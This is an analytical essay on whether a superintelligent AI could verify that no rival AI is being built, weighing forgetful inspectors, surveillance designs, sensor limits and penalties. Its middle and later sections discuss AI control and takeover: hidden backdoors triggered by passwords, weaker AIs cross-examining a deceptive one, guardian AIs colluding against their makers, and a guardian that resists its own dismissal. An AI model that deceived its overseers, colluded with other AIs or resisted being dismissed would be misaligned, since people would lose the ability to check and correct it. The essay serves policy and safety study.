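If the compute needed to build a rival AI keeps falling, human inspectors will eventually have to choose between missing rivals and watching nearly everyone. A superintelligent inspector might postpone that choice by learning more from the same evidence. Nobody has built one, so most claims about it are inferences from the record of human inspections and from proposals for weaker AIs.

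### Which old failures a guardian would mend

The clearest gain would be in analysis. Nobody followed up the early signs that Iraq was buying centrifuge parts. A guardian could read every trade record and technical journal it had access to, and combine clues that were each too weak to justify a question.

Suppose one site in 10,000 hides a rival AI project, and each clue is twice as likely to appear at such a site as at an innocent one. Ten independent clues multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability from 0.01 per cent to about 9 per cent. Fifteen clues raise it to 77 per cent. Human analysts would struggle to combine clues this way for thousands of sites at once.

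But a cheat who knows what the guardian looks for can remove or fake several clues together, and some activities leave little evidence to begin with. Iraq made the equipment for Tarmiya itself, which left few foreign trade records, and its secret destruction of its weapons in 1991 removed the evidence that could have cleared it in 2003. A guardian might have judged the odds that Iraq still had weapons better than the intelligence agencies did, but it could not have settled the question by reasoning alone.

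A guardian could also open a case without waiting for a government to make an accusation. Governments have never used their right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because they feared embarrassment or retaliation. A guardian would have no allies to protect and no military bases to open in return. If the founders gave it the right to start inspections itself, it would almost completely solve this problem, as automatic triggers might. It would need that right because intelligence alone would not get it into a site such as Tarmiya.

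Slow responses and lost access are harder to fix without creating a new problem. A guardian could act without waiting for a council, and could refuse to leave when a government told it to go. It could do so only if it was stronger than the states it inspected, so fixing these problems this way would remove the consent on which peacetime inspection has always depended.

Suspicion of the inspectors would get worse, because a guardian with an army would choose the targets as well as collect the findings.

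### Inspectors that forget

An AI inspector could forget what it had seen, an advantage no human inspector can match. The guardian could load a copy of an AI onto a sealed computer at a laboratory, let it read everything there, take out only a one-word verdict, and erase the copy. Nobody appears to have published a full design for such an inspector, so its strengths and weaknesses are conjecture.

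A verdict of "compliant", "in violation" or "unclear" carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, so twelve visits a year would release at most about 19 bits. A ten-kilobyte description of a secret training method contains about 80,000 bits, so an inspector would need more than 4,000 years to leak it through its verdicts. The reporting time would also have to be fixed, because an inspector that could choose which second of an hour to report in could send any of 10,800 messages, or about 13 bits, each time.

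A superintelligent inspector would work better in an AI laboratory than managed access does, because it could read the training code without revealing it. It would also address part of Iran's complaint, since governments would learn whether a site complied but nothing about its layout or staff.

Both sides would have to trust the computer, because a host that controlled it could change the verdict and a guardian that controlled it could keep a copy of what the inspector had read. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things engineers still have to build. Erasure also needs proof, and the early test of memory wiping for Plan A's data centres fell well short of providing it.

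Theft is a greater danger. If the visiting inspector were a superintelligence and the host extracted it, the host would have a superintelligence of its own, which the guardian exists to prevent. The copy sent to inspect should therefore be much weaker than the guardian, able to read code and logs but of little use to a rival. The guardian would then give up much of its intelligence in the one place where it examines the evidence directly.

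Erasure also destroys the reasons for a verdict. UNSCOM published its case against the Al Hakam factory in detail, but a laboratory told only that it was "in violation" could not rebut the verdict, and nobody else could tell whether the inspector had made a mistake. The founders could have the inspector leave sealed notes, which an appeal court could open if the host asked. An innocent host would have good reason to ask, while a guilty one would keep the notes sealed, in which case the court could let the verdict stand.

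### Three designs for finding undeclared sites

Inspectors that forget are useful only at sites the guardian knows about. The way it searches for sites it doesn't know about determines how much it has to know about everyone else. Three designs seem worth comparing.

| Design | 10,000 undeclared chips in one place | 100 undeclared chips | What the guardian knows about ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
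| Declared sites only | Misses them | Misses them | Almost nothing |
| Declared sites and outside sensing | Probably finds them | Usually misses them | Little, while dangerous sites are large |
| Wide collection, opened on suspicion | Probably finds them | Often finds them | Almost anything that leaves a record |

A guardian that inspected only declared sites would know about people who work in data centres and chip factories, but hardly anything about anyone else. It would also have missed Tarmiya, Natanz and Fordow, so this approach is too weak for a task in which the consequences of one miss might be impossible to undo.

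Outside sensing adds a short, agreed list of measurements. Wasil and colleagues sort ten ways to verify AI agreements into those that need little or no access, those that need the suspect's permission, and those that need rules about the hardware. To find undeclared sites, a guardian would rely on methods that don't need the suspect's permission, such as satellite images, electricity records and tracking of chip shipments. Chips could also report their own location, signed with a secret key. They would need to reveal only roughly where they were, but a smuggler who extracted the key could fake a chip's location.

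Such sensing can exclude small users. Baker and colleagues confine their methods to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A guardian might ask electricity companies to name every customer drawing more than 500 kilowatts, enough for about 700 H100s before cooling. The list would include hospitals, factories and some large shops, but no ordinary homes. It would contain no information about hospital patients.

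Better algorithms would create pressure to lower that limit. If the compute needed for a dangerous project fell by two-thirds each year, the equivalent threshold would be 167 kilowatts after one year, 19 after three and about 6 after four. A home charger for an electric car draws about 7 kilowatts, so after four years the guardian would be collecting data on households and learning when people charged their cars. The founders could set a permanent floor that no ordinary household reaches, and accept that the guardian would miss dangerous projects below it. Without a floor, repeated adjustments would turn outside sensing into blanket surveillance.

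Under wide collection, the guardian would store payments, messages, locations and camera footage from nearly everyone, and promise to look at them only when it suspected something. This approach would miss the least, although it might still miss work on an offline computer or an idea in someone's head.

There is a respectable case for letting the guardian record everyone and search the archive only when it has a suspect. A shop's camera records every customer, but the staff usually watch the recording only after a theft, and most people accept that. The archive would also let the guardian trace a suspect's chips back to their suppliers. The IAEA has no such record for Iran's centrifuges and cannot restore its lost knowledge of them.

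If the suspicion has to come from outside the archive, the archive cannot give the guardian its first lead to an undeclared site, which was the main reason to collect it. But if the guardian may scan the archive for suspicious patterns, it is looking at everyone all the time. Even if each scan wrongly flagged only one person in a million, it would flag 8,000 of the world's eight billion people.

Wide collection is less bounded than an inspection regime because it monitors people in general, without prior suspicion, and limits only what happens to the data afterwards. If a guardian broke a rule against looking at the data, it would immediately have years of records on everyone, whereas a guardian that broke a rule against collecting would start with no stored records. Courts could hold the encryption keys, but that would help only if the guardian could neither break the encryption nor manipulate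 the judges.

Outside sensing with a fixed floor is the best of the three as long as a rival needs a large site. It still depends on people believing that the guardian stays within the list.

### Why limits might not reassure anyone

The argument against relying on that belief has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A limit on an inspector reassures people only if they can check that the inspector keeps to it.
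2. An inspector far more capable than they are could exceed the limit without their noticing.
3. Formal limits on a superintelligent guardian therefore do not reassure them.

An honest guardian and a deceptive one would look alike, so people would be in the same position even if the guardian kept every promise. The argument therefore doesn't assume that the guardian cheats.

The first premise is too strong as stated. Patients trust surgeons even though they are unconscious during the operation and can't check what happens. But they have indirect evidence, such as the surgeon's licence, past results and the nurses in the room. A new guardian would have no past results, and even a long clean record would prove little, because it would leave out anything the guardian had hidden. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification in general terms as one party's ability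 to attest to the actions of another. The guardian could attest to people's actions, but they would largely be unable to attest to the guardian's.

The guardian's loyalties would have to be checked too. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* warns that even if companies succeed in aligning their AIs, a tiny group or a single person could end up controlling the world's only army of superintelligences. A guardian might follow its limits perfectly while its makers could still change them in secret.

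The second premise looks easier to attack, and most proposals for making powerful AIs trustworthy can be read as attacks on it.

### Weaker AIs as cross-examiners

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how a country with weaker AIs might use a stronger AI it didn't trust. Following an argument is often easier than finding it, so the weaker AIs could question the stronger one and check each step of its answers. Rules could make lying harder still, as registering hypotheses before an experiment does in science. Shulman cites work at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which GPT-4 tried to write programs with hidden flaws while researchers tested ways to get correct code without letting the flaws through. They made some progress but didn't stop every flaw.

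Cross-examination could work quite well on a question such as why the guardian had inspected a particular laboratory. The weaker AIs could check whether the power readings and chip records justified the visit. It would work much less well for finding what the guardian had left out. The guardian's account of its own conduct is a kind of declaration, and questioning tests whether a declaration is correct far better than whether it is complete. If the guardian had broken into a million phones and denied it, the examiners would need evidence from another source.

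Shulman claims only that the method could bridge part of the gap, and he warns about backdoors, where someone trains an AI to behave normally until it receives a secret password and then change sides. He points out that Russia and China can't find every hidden flaw in Windows by examining it, and that even a complete history of how a program was made may not be enough. He imagines a contractor whose code word turns the American military's AIs into the contractor's own. A password to the guardian would be worth far more, because its owner would control the inspector of every laboratory in the world. Shulman suggests that extra training, or majority votes among several AIs, might make such triggers harmless, but he thinks present methods fall well short of certainty.

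Shulman expects the problem to become relatively easy once the technology matures, because each country could then train and rely on its own AI. A guardian would prevent this, since its task is to stop anyone else from building an AI that could match it. Everyone it watched would remain in the weaker position that he considers the hard case.

### Treaty-following AI, plain sensors and rival inspectors

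*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their state's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. This is meant to spare governments some intrusive monitoring of one another's AIs, and to stop the AIs from exploiting loopholes. The agents would interpret the treaty under the ordinary international rules, or under special rules with a court to settle disputes.

A guardian built this way would refuse to exceed its limits, as a conscientious official refuses an illegal order. This is better than a rule that the guardian merely has reasons to obey. But people would still need to know that the training had worked and that nobody had added a backdoor, so the second premise still holds. The proposal is also for agents that states deploy, and under it the law would treat those agents' acts as the state's own. If no state controlled the guardian, its victims would have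 nobody to hold responsible.

Physical limits on sensors are a better answer, because no amount of intelligence can recover information a sensor never recorded. New START's neutron detector had this kind of limit. A meter that reported a data centre's average power use once a minute, as an eight-bit number, would send about half a megabyte a year. Nobody could extract a conversation or a large model's weights from that. Baker and colleagues recommend thoroughly vetting and constraining sensors to protect sensitive information. Engineers from the inspected countries could take some of the meters apart to check them.

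A clever reader can still learn a lot from a detailed record. Second-by-second power readings from a home can show when someone boils a kettle or goes to bed, so the founders should choose the coarsest measurement that is enough to answer the inspector's question. The larger gap is in equipment the guardian doesn't own. Phones with microphones are everywhere, and a superintelligence could presumably break into them.

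Other AIs could watch for that. In Plan A, AIs from different companies and countries monitor each AI's actions and report anything suspicious to people. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that none of the scenario's control measures would hold a true superintelligence. A guardian could instead consist of several superintelligences, built by governments that distrust one another, each auditing the rest. This would restore some of the mutual inspection in New START. But any member that broke away would become a rival, and the members might find it easier to reach agreement with one another than with the humans who made them.

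Human inspectors would be most useful before the guardian had any power, while people could still refuse to grant it. Shulman wants rival factions to audit powerful AIs together, and a large supermajority to approve the AIs' motives before they take over police or military work. Later, people could check the meters and question the guardian's published decisions, but they would have to take much of its other conduct on trust. The argument therefore mostly holds, except for simple sensors that people can open and examine.

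### Whether anyone could leave

Under New START, each side had some leverage over the other's inspectors because inspections were reciprocal and either side could withdraw. A guardian has no missile bases for countries to inspect in return, and it could not do its job if a country could leave the inspection regime and then build whatever it liked.

A narrower right of exit might be possible. MIRI's draft treaty requires operators to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify. A guardian's founders could make this a choice, letting any country end inspections by giving up the equipment being inspected, much as a gun owner can end firearms inspections by handing in the gun. The country would lose most of its AI industry but keep its independence in other matters. This choice would be realistic only while dangerous projects needed special chips, because if ordinary computers were enough,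 a country would have to give up computers to leave.

Humanity as a whole might also want to dismiss the guardian. Goertzel's AI nanny would step down within 200 years, and founders could require a renewal vote much sooner. Shulman's discussion of coups shows why such a vote might not be enough. He argues that AIs that serve as soldiers must refuse illegal orders and must also resist illegal reprogramming, because otherwise a plotter would reprogram them first. A guardian with the same duty would have to decide whether an attempt to dismiss it was legal. In the Latin American constitutional crises that Shulman recalls, the army ended up choosing between the president and the congress, but the guardian would be judging a dispute in which it was one of the sides.

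Dismissal could be dangerous even if the guardian accepted it, because it would leave behind a large stock of chips with no inspector. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that Tom Davidson calls the similar stock in Plan A "dry tinder". One remedy is to limit the amount of computing power instead of what people do with it. This would be costly, but it would make dismissing the guardian less dangerous.

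### Plan A's partial guardian

Plan A ends with something close to a guardian. In the scenario, AIs about as capable as the best human experts spend roughly a decade working on alignment. Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that AIs are fully aligned, governments hand them what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer", while people keep the policy layer. An American president or Chinese leader would still run the country day to day, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The case for the handover is that the main remaining dangers by then, including nuclear war and a collapse of the deal, would come from people.

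The AIs would also advise on when it was safe to build a superintelligence, and the essay supports waiting until 2100 if they asked for that long. This overlaps with a guardian's task, but the example is only partial because the AIs would not yet be superintelligent when they took over and would serve several countries with different values. They would probably settle conflicts by "incomprehensible economic bargaining", which would be hard for any human inspector to follow.

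People in AI circles have argued about such plans since autumn 2026 under the name "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits the essayist Scott Alexander with the clearest definition, which is that humans keep putting their own interests first but may serve them best by putting aligned AIs in control. One of the five versions Alexander describes is "Night Watchman", a name that recalls the minimal state of political philosophy, which protects people from violence and otherwise leaves them alone. A limited guardian would presumably belong near that end of the range.

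Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under a ruling AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to one. The objection about democracy is weaker against a guardian that only inspects, since people would still govern themselves in everything except building rivals to it. But the objection about consent still applies in full, because one company or a few governments could create a guardian that bound everyone.

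The founders might not get that consent if they asked for it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly rejected it in late November 2026, but Williams doubts him because other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds every alternative worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. In that case, human inspectors would have to do all the work of prevention.

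### Penalties short of ruling

A food inspector can close a dirty kitchen but can't jail the cook or run the town. The kitchen reopens once it is clean, and the owner can appeal to a court that the inspector doesn't control. A guardian with similarly limited powers would only switch off unlawful chips.

It could act quickly and still leave the decision to people. The founders might let it freeze a suspicious site for three days on its own authority, after which the freeze would lapse unless a human council confirmed it. If the guardian checked 10,000 honest sites every month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, the cost in lost working days would be:

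*100 sites × 3 days × 12 months = 3,600 site-days a year*

That is about 0.1 per cent of the sites' total working time. The owners would be annoyed and might deserve compensation, but the error, unlike a mistaken air strike, would be easy to put right.

The founders could instead let a freeze continue until the council lifted it, but then the guardian could close any site whose owner lacked allies on the council. The better default depends on the breakout time. If a rival needs a year, the guardian can gather more evidence and try again after a freeze lapses, but a lapse could be fatal if the rival needs only a week.

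Nobody at an undeclared site would obey an order to switch off. Chips could be built to stop working unless someone regularly renewed their licence, so they could be shut down without forcing entry to the site. But whoever controlled the licences could also shut down AI that hospitals, banks and ministries depended on, and could use that power to dictate terms to them. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If five governments each held part of the licence key, the guardian could request a shutdown but not carry one out alone.

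None of this would stop a country that made its own chips and defended them with an army. Someone would have to use force. If human governments did, the guardian would remain an inspector, but those governments might hesitate, as they did over North Korea. If the guardian did, it would need to be able to defeat any army on Earth, and nobody could then overrule it on any subject. It would already rule on one matter, and only its own restraint would keep it from ruling on others.

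Dangerous ideas would strain the arrangement even without an army. The guardian can switch off a chip, but if someone discovered how to build a superintelligence on a laptop, the guardian would need the powers of a police state to stop that person from publishing and to find and silence everyone who had read the method.
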